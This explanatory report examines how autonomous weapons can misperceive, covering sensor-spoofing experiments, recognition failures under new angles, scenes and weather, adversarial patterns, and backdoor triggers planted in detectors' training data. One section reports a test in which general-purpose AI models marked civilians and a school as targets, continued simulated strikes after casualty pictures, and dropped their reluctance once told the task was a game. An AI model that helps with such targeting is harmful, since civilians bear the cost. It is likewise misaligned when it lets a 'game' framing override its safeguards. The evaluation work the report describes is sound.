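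The team got these results with a speaker fixed to the drone, 10 centimetres from the gyroscope. They calculated that a much louder source might work from about 37 metres, but did not test this. They also left out military drones because they could not get access to them.

The 2015 attack was closer to jamming than to spoofing, because it produced wild readings and a crash rather than a believable wrong course. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists later studies that went further and spoofed the readings of both gyroscopes and accelerometers, along with several ways of recovering the true values. One co-author works at South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, so armed forces are presumably aware of the problem. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) uses the 2015 experiment to illustrate how a small sensor error can pass through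 the estimate of a drone's state into its controls and destabilize the whole machine. It also reports that attackers have shaped false data to look like the noise an estimator expects.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

The V2U finds its position by looking for the best fit between its camera picture and stored terrain photographs. A robot can do something similar with lidar, by lining up each laser scan with the previous one or with a map. In both cases, false shapes can change which position fits best. No well-documented field experiment seems to have tested false shapes against a drone that navigates by terrain photographs, so the lidar experiments are the closest evidence. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first real-world spoofing of a lidar robot's position estimate over a long journey. It assumes that the robot used no other sensors for positioning.

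The best-documented lidar experiment targeted the detection of objects rather than position. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar past a pedestrian on a private road. A roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and aimed laser pulses at it to erase the pedestrian from its data. The car reached 60 km/h, while earlier experiments on moving vehicles had not gone above 5 km/h. The team tested two lidars, one of which used "pulse fingerprinting", a pattern in its pulses that helps it reject other light.

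| Results at 60 km/h, by distance to the pedestrian | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m | 60–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fingerprinting: attack success | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No fingerprinting: detection without an attack | 100% | 100% | 89% | 94% | 76% |
| Fingerprinting: attack success | 50% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fingerprinting: detection without an attack | 49% | 53% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

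The result for the first lidar is strong because at 20 to 30 metres the software always found the pedestrian without an attack and almost never during one. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the distance it travels before the driver or software reacts. The 50% for the second lidar is much harder to interpret, because at that distance its software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. Beyond 50 metres, the attack clearly defeated the fingerprinting.

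Software did not drive any vehicle at 60 km/h. In a separate test at up to 5 km/h, the attack hid an inflatable car from a self-driving vehicle with an older lidar, and the vehicle hit it. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of the car. The researchers also inserted a false wall, and the vehicle stayed stopped in front of it for as long as the attack lasted.

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide an object from a lidar on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but only from within 4 metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used only flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams. This could add objects to the lidar's data or remove them, and it made open-source self-driving software drive dangerously. Ordinary reflective surfaces might cause the same errors, so a weapon with lidar could misperceive a street of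 glass buildings even without enemy interference.

A radar measures distance from the delay of an echo and speed from the change in its frequency, so an attacker who sends a false echo can fake either. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a low-cost device that faked distance to a car radar and a later system that faked distance and speed together. Another team tried five kinds of deception, including false signals meant to cause emergency braking or a lane change, on a self-driving Lincoln MKZ in real-world surroundings. The experiment showed that the attacks were feasible on a real car, which is less informative than the lidar team's success rates at each distance.

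### Whether a second sensor helps

The Hornet Mini in Texas was vulnerable to GPS spoofing even though it combined GPS with inertial sensors, a magnetometer and an altimeter. For its height, the software ignored the GPS position and relied on the altimeter, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. When the spoofer made the drone appear to rise, the autopilot sent it down towards the ground. This result weakens a common objection to such experiments, that one false signal should not matter much because real weapons use sensor fusion.

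Adding a second sensor of the same type helps even less. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose, and its GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 kilometres off course and ran aground near Nantucket. Shipowners then made duplicate GPS units standard, which protects against a loose cable, but Bhatti and Humphreys point out that a spoofer would affect both units equally.

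Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, tested fusion more directly. They inserted a false, moving wall into lidar scans and ran the scans through three positioning programs, two of which fused lidar with inertial sensor data. In a simulation with 100 spoofer locations on each of three routes, an average of 87.2% of the attacks produced a position error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% for an older attack that used a stationary wall. The researchers then moved a real lidar through a building while a laser device attacked it, and the success rate was close to 100% for all three programs, including those that used fusion. They calculated that rate by running each program 100 times on each recording with different random starting values, so the runs were not 100 separate attacks.

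Fusion probably failed here because inertial sensors drift, and the software uses lidar to correct the drift. If the lidar data are false, the correction introduces the error. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) makes the more general point that false lidar data produce a wrong position when lidar dominates the fusion.

Nagata and colleagues detected lidar spoofing by keeping a separate estimate of movement from inertial data, without lidar corrections. Their software compared the direction and speed of movement in the two estimates and raised an alarm if they differed too much. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused. After an alarm, it discarded the lidar estimate and navigated by dead reckoning.

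This check would probably do worse on a munition. The 96% depends partly on how often attacks occurred in the simulation, and would fall if real attacks were rarer, as with the truck detections. The researchers say the check is hard to tune when the route is unknown. A munition can't measure its speed from wheels, as a robot can, so it must rely more on accelerometers, which drift. The false wall caused abrupt errors, but a spoofer working gradually could keep the difference small enough to pass for drift, as the Texas team did with the yacht.

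The second drone in the gyroscope experiment stayed in the air because its magnetometer did not respond to sound. A second sensor therefore helps most when the attack cannot affect it and the software does not let the false signal override its readings.

### From civilian machines to weapons

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their own weapons against false signals, so most public evidence comes from experiments on civilian drones, ships and cars. These experiments are probably a reasonable guide to Russia's cheap attack drones, because those drones use commercial parts, but they are less informative about expensive missiles with encrypted receivers and high-grade inertial sensors.

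Even among civilian products, a result for one sensor may not hold for another. Eight of the fifteen gyroscopes showed no effect, and fingerprinting changed the lidar results. Nagata and colleagues used an older lidar with a known scan pattern. They expect newer models that vary the timing of their pulses to be harder to spoof. A result for one lidar model is therefore weak evidence about another, and it is often impossible to find out which model a weapon carries.

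Many of the experiments also made things easy for the attacker. The speaker was on the drone and the GPS spoofer was on the yacht. Sato and colleagues knew the road and the height of the lidar, while an air defender may not know a munition's route. But a defender often knows which petrol station or truck park the munition will approach, and can set up equipment there in advance. States also have far more money than university laboratories. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers could each build an advanced spoofer within a year.

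These figures are not failure rates for weapons in war. The experimenters attacked on purpose, usually with a method they had developed for that kind of sensor, so a success rate of 96% does not indicate how often an enemy will attempt an attack or manage to aim it. The test vehicles also had no software for choosing targets. The yacht sailed on, 700 metres from its planned route, whereas an autonomous weapon in the wrong place would start looking for targets there.

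## Experiments and trials on target recognition

A weapon that is searching for targets can misperceive them even if every sensor reading is genuine. Researchers measure how much distribution shift lowers a model's performance by training it under one set of conditions and testing it under another. Armed forces have also tested their own software, but the public knows about those trials mostly from anecdotes.

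### How researchers score recognition

Accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly. It suits tests in which every picture contains one vehicle and the model only has to name its type. With 40 types, random guessing gives an accuracy of 2.5%.

If the model also has to find the objects, researchers usually report mean average precision, or mAP. The model draws a box around each suspected object and gives the box a confidence score. In the common version, mAP50, a box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A box of the right size around a truck can be off by a third of the truck's length and still count as correct. Researchers then gradually lower the minimum score for including a box, recording at each step what share of the included boxes is correct (precision) and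 what share of the real objects the model has found (recall). Averaging precision over all levels of recall, and then over all classes, gives mAP50.

The base-rate calculation requires the false-alarm rate at the one threshold a weapon uses in flight. mAP50 does not give that rate, and an mAP50 of 50% does not mean that half the detections are wrong.

### New scenes and new angles

Some of the largest measured losses come from radar images. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a dataset of the same name, for which a drone took radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. Its benchmark changes one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt, a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and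 SARATR-X, first trained on about 180,000 radar images.

| What changes between training and test | ConvNeXt accuracy | SARATR-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar waveband | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down), from 15° to 30–60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 21.1% | 26.4% |
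| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |

Changing the radar setting reduced accuracy far less than changing the angle or scene. The best of the ten models in the benchmark reached only 33.6% accuracy on the new scenes. Detection also worsened on new scenes, where even the best detector's mAP50 fell from 90.9% to 37.2%. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a small change in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, so pictures of one truck may differ more from each other than from pictures of another type of vehicle.

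The scene matters partly because the models learn to identify vehicles by their surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained the ConvNeXt network on the open-ground scenes and got 96.8% accuracy on other pictures from those scenes, but 22.8% on the new scenes. Shaya then trained and tested it on pictures with the vehicle blanked out. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly from the ground around it in 75.6% of pictures from the familiar scenes, but in only 6.9% from the new ones. When Shaya kept the vehicle and blanked out the surroundings instead, accuracy on new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

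The same shortcut exists in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been researchers' main benchmark for more than 25 years. Models score about 99% on the full images, but ConvNeXt still scored 73.3% with the vehicle removed, compared with 10% for guessing. A developer couldn't tell from the 99% score alone that a model was relying on the background. Pretraining on radar images didn't help. SARATR-X, which was pretrained this way, matched ConvNeXt on the full images but scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed, which suggests that it relied on the background even more.

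Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, but the official benchmark shows the same steep drop in scores. The 96% under "nothing systematic" is probably inflated, because pictures of a vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical and some probably ended up in both the training and test sets. The low scores may also look worse than they would be for a weapon, since confusing two models of heavy truck does no harm if the target profile is "heavy truck". However, every test picture contains a vehicle, so the classification test leaves out the harder task of searching a landscape for one.

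Shaya also measured the effect of angle with the amount of training data held constant. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding training angles helped only if they were closer to the test angle.

Partial gaps in the training data were worse than complete ones. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training pictures at the test angle. When most types had such pictures and a few did not, accuracy for those few dropped to 9.0%, because the network assigned most of their pictures to the types it had been trained on at that angle. If an army has collected steep-angle pictures of enemy trucks but none of the local delivery vans, its software might tend to label the vans as enemy trucks, and adding more pictures of enemy trucks could make this worse.

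### Weather, season and region

Most of the *ATRNet-STAR* flights took place at night in dry weather, so they provide little evidence about rain or snow. Infrared cameras also work at night, but *YOLOatr* (2025) warns that their images vary greatly with weather, time of day, viewpoint and sensor calibration. It adds that researchers have been unable to get large labelled sets of military infrared images because of confidentiality.

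In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one infrared detector scored 77.6 out of 100 on clean pictures and 7.9 on pictures with simulated snow. Simulated motion blur lowered the score only to 51.7. The best of five variants of the detector reached about 15 in snow. Real snow also cools the ground and covers warm surfaces, which an image filter may not reproduce, so these scores suggest that snow can impair detection but do not estimate performance in winter. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tested models that detect drones, also found that snow caused the largest loss, followed by fog and rain. Every model showed this order, but the size of the loss varied between models when the predicted boxes had to fit the drones tightly.

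Real outdoor tests of landmine detection also show a seasonal effect. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) combined visible and thermal images from a drone. The average mAP50 was 50.8% on January afternoons and 29.3% at noon in May. Plastic anti-tank mines were the easiest to find, but their score also fell, from 76.2% at noon in January to 51.2% at noon in May. The month mattered more than the hour, since the January averages all lay between 46.7% and 50.8%. Because only two months were compared, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the season and how much from conditions on the test days.

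Camera height also changes how a target looks in a picture. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that one older detector performed 50% worse on aerial pictures than on ground-level ones, and another performed 30% worse. The aerial and ground-level pictures came from different datasets, so height was probably not the only cause.

Vehicle detectors trained on aerial images from one region also do worse in others, where the roads, vehicles and light are different, as Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. The researchers trained detectors on synthetic images made to resemble the new region, which raised AP50 (the single-class version of mAP50) by 4 to 23% compared with training on the original region alone. Developers can therefore recover some of the loss if they know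 where the weapon will be used and can get images of the place beforehand, but they cannot prepare it this way for unexpected conditions after launch, such as snow.

### Camouflage and adversarial patterns

An enemy can also change the scene on purpose. Ordinary camouflage hides features that a person would use as well. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test set of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which work in more than one waveband. The pictures are mostly close-ups from the ground and the vehicles generally remain visible, but similar types are hard to tell apart once a net hides their details. A weapon could therefore detect a vehicle correctly and still mistake a friendly Leopard 2 tank for a Russian T-90. Infrared cameras can detect vehicles through some visual camouflage, but coatings and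 heat management can hide or break up a vehicle's heat signature, according to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026).

Adversarial examples exploit the features that a model has learned, which may mean nothing to a person. A researcher with a copy of the model can calculate how each pixel affects its output and adjust the pixels to produce a wrong answer. Den Hollander, Adhikari and colleagues tested this digitally in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), adding patches to aerial pictures of large military assets rather than to the assets themselves. A patch over a small part of an asset could stop the detector from finding any of it.

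To fool a munition's image recognition, people on the ground have to print or paint a pattern that keeps working as the distance, light and viewing angle change, because they cannot edit the images inside the munition. Du, Chen and colleagues tested such patterns on real cars in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They placed printed patches on or near the cars, photographed the cars from above and found that the detector did significantly worse. The cars were civilian, and public tests of this kind on full-sized military vehicles seem to be rare.

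Tests on smaller objects measure the effect of viewing angle better. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to fool an image classifier from different angles. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of their photographs, and gave a baseball with another pattern the intended wrong label in 59%. But an approaching munition captures many images of a vehicle, so a pattern that fails in some of them may not protect the vehicle.

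A pattern may also fail against a different model. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020), Wu, Lim and colleagues tested printed posters and clothes and found that patterns generally worked less well on detectors they hadn't been designed against. This should protect a weapon whose software is secret more than one whose computer the enemy has captured. The Molniya modules that investigators read in Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted, so Ukraine could in principle test patterns against the real code instead of relying on plastic sheeting.

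These physical tests on cars and clothes mainly concern hiding from detection. If a weapon fails to detect a tank, the tank survives, and civilians are at risk only if the weapon goes on to attack something else. A pattern that makes the software classify a bus as a tank, as the turtle was classified as a rifle, would lead directly to an unintended engagement. An army has much more reason to hide its tanks than to disguise buses as tanks, although it might put such a pattern on an empty vehicle as a cheap decoy.

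### Accounts of American military tests

The most quoted military statistic comes from a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force, which Defense One reported that December. Simpson described an experimental targeting tool that had learned to recognize a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received pictures of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but gave its answers about 90% confidence. Simpson called the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

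The account fits the radar results on viewing angle, and it also shows that the tool was overconfident. A tool that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence could still be useful, because an engagement rule that required 90% confidence would keep it from firing. This tool would have met that requirement while being wrong three times out of four. But the Air Force apparently hasn't published the tool's name or the number of pictures, and Simpson used round numbers, so his figures are much weaker evidence than a benchmark that others can repeat.

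The story about the Marines is even less formal. Paul Scharre recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on what he was told by Phil Root, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Engineers spent several days training a robot's detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres away. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted the whole way, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree.

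No published report on the exercise seems to exist, so it is unclear how well the detector spotted people who walked normally. If it often missed them too, its failure to detect the somersaulting Marines does not show that somersaults fooled it. However, the Marines' tricks needed no access to the software, and the engineers had apparently not thought of them. A weapon that uses the detector to find people to attack would not attack those it misses. But if a weapon uses it to hold fire when civilians are near the target, missing someone who is crawling or carrying a large box could kill them.

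Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a company demonstration in October 2020 in which an executive claimed that a targeting algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The video, however, marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. A single video can't establish an error rate, and the company may have chosen this one to show off the algorithm.

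### One strike on a Swedish range

In January 2026 a Swedish drone selected and attacked a target by itself on a snow-covered test range. The drone was part of BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme for cheap loitering munitions and ran software from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had drawn the map and set the limits of the exercise, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene.

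The flight shows that a small drone can complete all the steps from detection to attack, at least once and in snow, but it is very weak evidence of how often the software would choose correctly. A single successful test gives 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 5%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. TechRadar also does not say what the other objects were, and picking an armoured vehicle from a row of wooden crates would be much easier than from a row of tractors.

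The drone stayed connected throughout the exercise, so the pilot could presumably have stopped it, and the trial did not show what happens when jamming cuts the link. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike, and a company has more reason to publicize a hit than a miss. If Scaleout made other attempts, their results would matter more than this one's.

### General-purpose models and military images

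The models described so far were built to recognize particular objects. In November 2026, news outlets reported that general-purpose AI models had picked civilians as military targets. The original source is Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published on 17 November. Vals AI, an independent company that evaluates AI models, tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

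The report combines two questions: whether a model recognizes what is in a picture, and whether it agrees to help with an attack. In one test, models reported whether people were visible in pictures from a drone. Positive reports led to simulated strikes, after which the models saw pictures of the casualties. GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations and saw casualty pictures after 20 of its reports. If the drone pictures for those 20 reports did show people, the model recognized them correctly, and its fault was continuing. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, describes "not overthink safety" and "just report" as prompts from the researchers, but the original report shows similar words in the models' own reasoning.

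In a second test, models marked targets in mostly computer-generated pictures from attack and observation drones. Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian account, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 chose at least one target in 71% of the drone tests and GPT-6 Astra in only 6%. When the researchers said that it was a game, GPT-6 Astra's share rose to 92%. These percentages count any chosen target, which could be a tank, so they are not error rates. The rise must come mostly from greater willingness to choose targets, since calling the test a game doesn't make them easier to recognize.

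The third test used real satellite pictures of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. Vals AI asked each model 32 times to identify military targets there. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 5.5 selected the school 22 times, and 23 times when told the task was a game. OpenAI's models never selected it in the ordinary test, but three of them selected it 9, 11 and 13 times in the game version.

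Claude's result hardly changed with the game, so reluctance to help probably had little effect on it. The model seems to have misjudged the building, even though, according to Albeu, one of the pictures showed a playground with children. The OpenAI models' results are harder to interpret. Their zero result may mean that they recognized the school or that they declined to mark targets, and the game may also have changed what they counted as a target. All 32 questions were about one place, so they measure how consistently a model makes one mistake, not how often it would confuse schools with barracks elsewhere.

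Vals AI says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy or establish how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Bloomberg that the test assessed image recognition, not its model's performance in a real military operation, and that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Albeu says the models are also too slow to steer a drone directly. Drones such as the Molniya carry a small computer that may run a much simpler recognition network. Such a network cannot refuse an order, so the findings on willingness don't apply to it. It can still mistake a school for a military building, and its error rate may be higher or lower than Claude's.

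Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies self-driving cars, wants governments to pay for physical test ranges for military AI. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Cummings, 2026), she argues that some hidden failures appear only in real-world tests and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic. The Vals test has the same weakness because it used generated drone pictures, and a model may respond differently to camera images of a real ambulance.

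A general-purpose model could also affect a weapon without being installed in it. According to EconoTimes, Vals warned that such models could help produce training data for autonomous targeting systems. If a developer used one to label satellite pictures and didn't check the results, and the model had marked a school as a military building, the weapon's own network would learn that error.

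## Cyber interference and the shift from human error to machine error

Human error during development complicates one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons, which is that they remove human error from the battlefield. A developer who lets a mislabelled school into a weapon's training data is probably not frightened, exhausted or under fire, but the mistake is still human and may kill people months later.

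### The case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, expects that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. His first reason is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a soldier in danger might shoot.

Robots also need not feel fear or anger, and Arkin thinks they could combine information from more sources than a person can in the same time. They could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect, which he cites as a likely factor in the Vincennes shootdown. According to a report for the US Office of Naval Research, robots are also immune to sleep deprivation, fatigue and low morale.

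Arkin's main evidence on soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

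These figures are good evidence that anger goes with worse treatment of civilians, but they mostly concern deliberate acts, such as kicking, in which the soldier usually knows that the victim is a civilian. A machine without anger would not do this, but it might still be worse than a soldier at telling civilians from fighters, and Arkin lists that ability among the "daunting problems" that researchers have yet to solve.

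Some of the advantages depend on choices that a designer may not make. A robot can hold fire when uncertain, but an army that worries about missing targets can set a low threshold for attack. A machine can also make something like the error of scenario fulfillment without being under stress. In Shaya's radar tests, a network still classified vehicles from the ground around them after Shaya had blanked the vehicles out.

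### Where the errors go

An autonomous weapon replaces a soldier's judgement at the moment of attack with judgements that designers, data labellers and mission planners made earlier. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed partly because of human error far from the battlefield, as its designers had expected it to move every few hours.

Shifting the source of errors to engineers in an office has advantages. Engineers have time, can check one another's work, and can correct a fault in every weapon once they find it. But they cannot see the street the weapon will fly over, and every copy has the fault until they find and correct it.

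Suppose soldiers make ten wrong attacks in 1,000 engagements, four because of fear, fatigue or haste and six because of poor information. A machine with the same information would avoid the first four, but it would still make the other six and some new ones. It does better than the soldiers only if it adds fewer than four. Nobody seems to have published how many wrong attacks a real weapon avoids or how many it adds. The figure for mistaken identification in Afghanistan that Work cites does not separate errors caused by fear from those caused by poor information.

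Making fewer errors than humans may not be enough to make an autonomous weapon acceptable. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* gives the example of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, though a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10%. Most people would probably accept those cars, but a commander might be less willing to accept a weapon whose few mistakes include attacks on ambulances that any private would have recognized.

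Enemy interference also changes the comparison between human and machine error. An enemy can frighten, exhaust and deceive soldiers, but it cannot edit what they learned in training, as it may be able to do with software.

### Changing the model from inside

Cyber interference alters the software, stored data or messages that a weapon uses to build its environment model. Signal spoofing feeds false signals to the sensors without altering any of these. A spoofer generally has to be within range while the weapon is operating, and the false signal stops when the transmitter does, but an intruder can change a file from another continent months before the weapon operates, and the change stays until somebody finds it.

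*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 UNIDIR paper by Kerstin Vignard, counts fooled sensors among the ways cyber operations could subvert a weapon. The distinction between fooling a sensor and tampering with files still matters in practice, because a better antenna helps only against false satellite signals, and tampering has to be prevented by other means, such as a well-guarded file server.

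The training data is the earliest place an attacker can interfere. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, explain in *AutoDetect* (2025) that developing military recognition software without public datasets or ready-made models is very slow and sometimes impossible. They assume that developers will not inspect every picture in a large public dataset, since this is rarely practical. INSS, an Israeli security think tank, also warns that armed forces increasingly depend on data and models they do not fully control.

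Attackers can also exploit components from outside suppliers. Much of the technology comes from civilian companies, and according to Vignard, armed forces often have to add military-grade security afterwards. A supplier's code may contain a deliberate back door or a mistake that an enemy finds first. In 2014 Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's head of operational testing, concluded that nearly all the American weapon systems his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack.

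Updates repair software faults, but they can also introduce new ones to every weapon that installs them. Skipping updates leaves existing flaws in place. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and fixes them. An intruder has little time after launch to exploit a flaw in a munition that flies for 40 minutes, but much more in a torpedo that waits on the sea floor for months. The torpedo's owner may also have no communications link for sending a fix.

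An intruder may need to make only a small change to a mission file, which holds maps, target lists and protected sites, to misdirect a weapon. In the truck-park example, an intruder could move the stored centre of the search square 300 metres east before launch. The munition would then fly to the haulage yard with perfect satellite reception. Its position estimate would be correct, so comparing GPS with the inertial sensors would reveal no error. Deleting a hospital from the list of protected sites would be even harder to notice, because no sensor on the munition measures whether a building is on a list. A clerk could produce the same file by mistyping a coordinate or leaving out a line. A digital signature can show that a file has changed since an officer approved it, but not that the approved file was correct.

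Autonomy makes this sort of tampering more useful to an enemy. To hijack a remotely piloted aircraft, an intruder has to reproduce its controls and fly it. According to Defense One, an intruder would only have to alter an autonomous weapon's high-level instructions, and the weapon would carry them out.

Links between weapons are the last point of entry. Suppose that several munitions share their detections, and each may attack once two of them have reported the same target. One false message then supplies half of the required evidence. If the second munition also lowers its own threshold because the first has "seen" a tank, the two reports are no longer independent, and the rule provides much less protection than its designers intended. (Interference with the link that carries an abort command is a separate problem.)

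### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning can make a model worse overall, which its developers will probably notice. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger during training, so that the model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but makes a chosen error whenever a particular mark or object appears. An adversarial example, by contrast, exploits weaknesses in a model that nobody has tampered with.

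To test an attack on software that recognizes military vehicles, Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They tampered with some of the training pictures so that a small patch would make the software report a military truck. If the patch worked on a civilian car, a weapon looking for military trucks could attack the car.

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) used everyday photographs and assumed a much more powerful attacker, who controlled the training process as well as the data. The table gives their results for making marked objects disappear from the detector's output. The clean score is the model's performance on ordinary pictures. Liezenga and colleagues measure it with F1, which combines precision and recall, while Dunnett and colleagues use a strict version of mAP.

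| Experiment | What the attacker altered | Attack success | Effect on the clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues, YOLOv10 detector | 20% of training pictures | 5–10% | From 95 to 88–92 |
| Same detector | 30% | 17–39% | From 95 to 80–86 |
| Same detector | 40% | 37–50% | From 95 to 65–77 |
| Dunnett and colleagues, three detectors | 50%, plus the training process | 97–98% | 1 to 6 points lower |

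The attack on military vehicles was fairly weak. It rarely worked with 20% of the pictures altered, and with 40% altered the software became so bad on ordinary pictures that its developers would almost certainly have noticed. Even the successes are doubtful, because the tampered models often labelled unmarked vehicles as military trucks too, sometimes as often as marked ones. The models may have learned from the false labels in general instead of from the patch. The dataset was also small, and the vehicles in its pictures were unusually large.

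Dunnett and colleagues agree that altering data alone is an unreliable way to plant a hidden trigger in a detector. Their own attack worked because it also changed how the model learned. This assumes the attacker has more access, which is plausible because companies often rent computing power, outsource training or start from a model that somebody else has trained. The attack was weaker on photographs of traffic signs with real markers on them. In those photographs, the detector missed 60 to 85% of the signs when the marker was in a position used in training.

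Other results suggest that much less tampering can be enough. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the attack's success rate against one detector levelled off once about 0.9% of the training data was altered, and normal detection stayed stable. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found success rates of 97 to 100%, but for simple models that classify small pictures of digits and clothes. The results vary so much that no single percentage can serve as a safe limit. The share of data an attacker must alter depends on the type of model, the trigger and what else the attacker controls.

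Ordinary testing misses a hidden trigger because the test pictures, however many there are, do not contain it. In *ODPure* (2026), a disappearance attack lowered a detector's mAP on clean pictures only from 72.0% to 71.6%, a change that a developer could easily put down to chance. Even the six-point loss in the worst of Dunnett's cases is visible only to someone who has an untampered version for comparison, which a ministry that buys a finished model usually won't have.

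The trigger need not look suspicious either. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) used an ordinary mug. Testers who add odd stickers to their pictures would not find that trigger, and they cannot try every object.

There are two partial defences. A buyer can retrain the model on trusted pictures, but when Dunnett and colleagues did this with 50 or 100 clean pictures, the disappearance attack still worked more than 40% of the time in most cases. A developer can also scan the training pictures for alterations. Given one altered and one clean picture from the military set, the scanner that Liezenga and colleagues built would rate the altered one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. But the scanner looks for patches that do not belong in a scene, so it would probably do worse with a mug on a table, and a buyer who never receives the training data cannot use it.

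### One hundred weapons with the same fault

Human errors and software errors also differ in how they spread. Two groups of 100 weapons on the same mission could both average one failure per mission. In the first group, each weapon has an independent 1% chance of failing. In the second, all the weapons share one fault, and there is a 1% chance that conditions on the mission will trigger it and make all 100 fail.

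| Outcome of one mission | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If $n$ weapons each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

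$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

The standard deviation here rises from about 1 failure with no correlation to 3.3 with a correlation of only 0.1, and to about 10 with perfect correlation.

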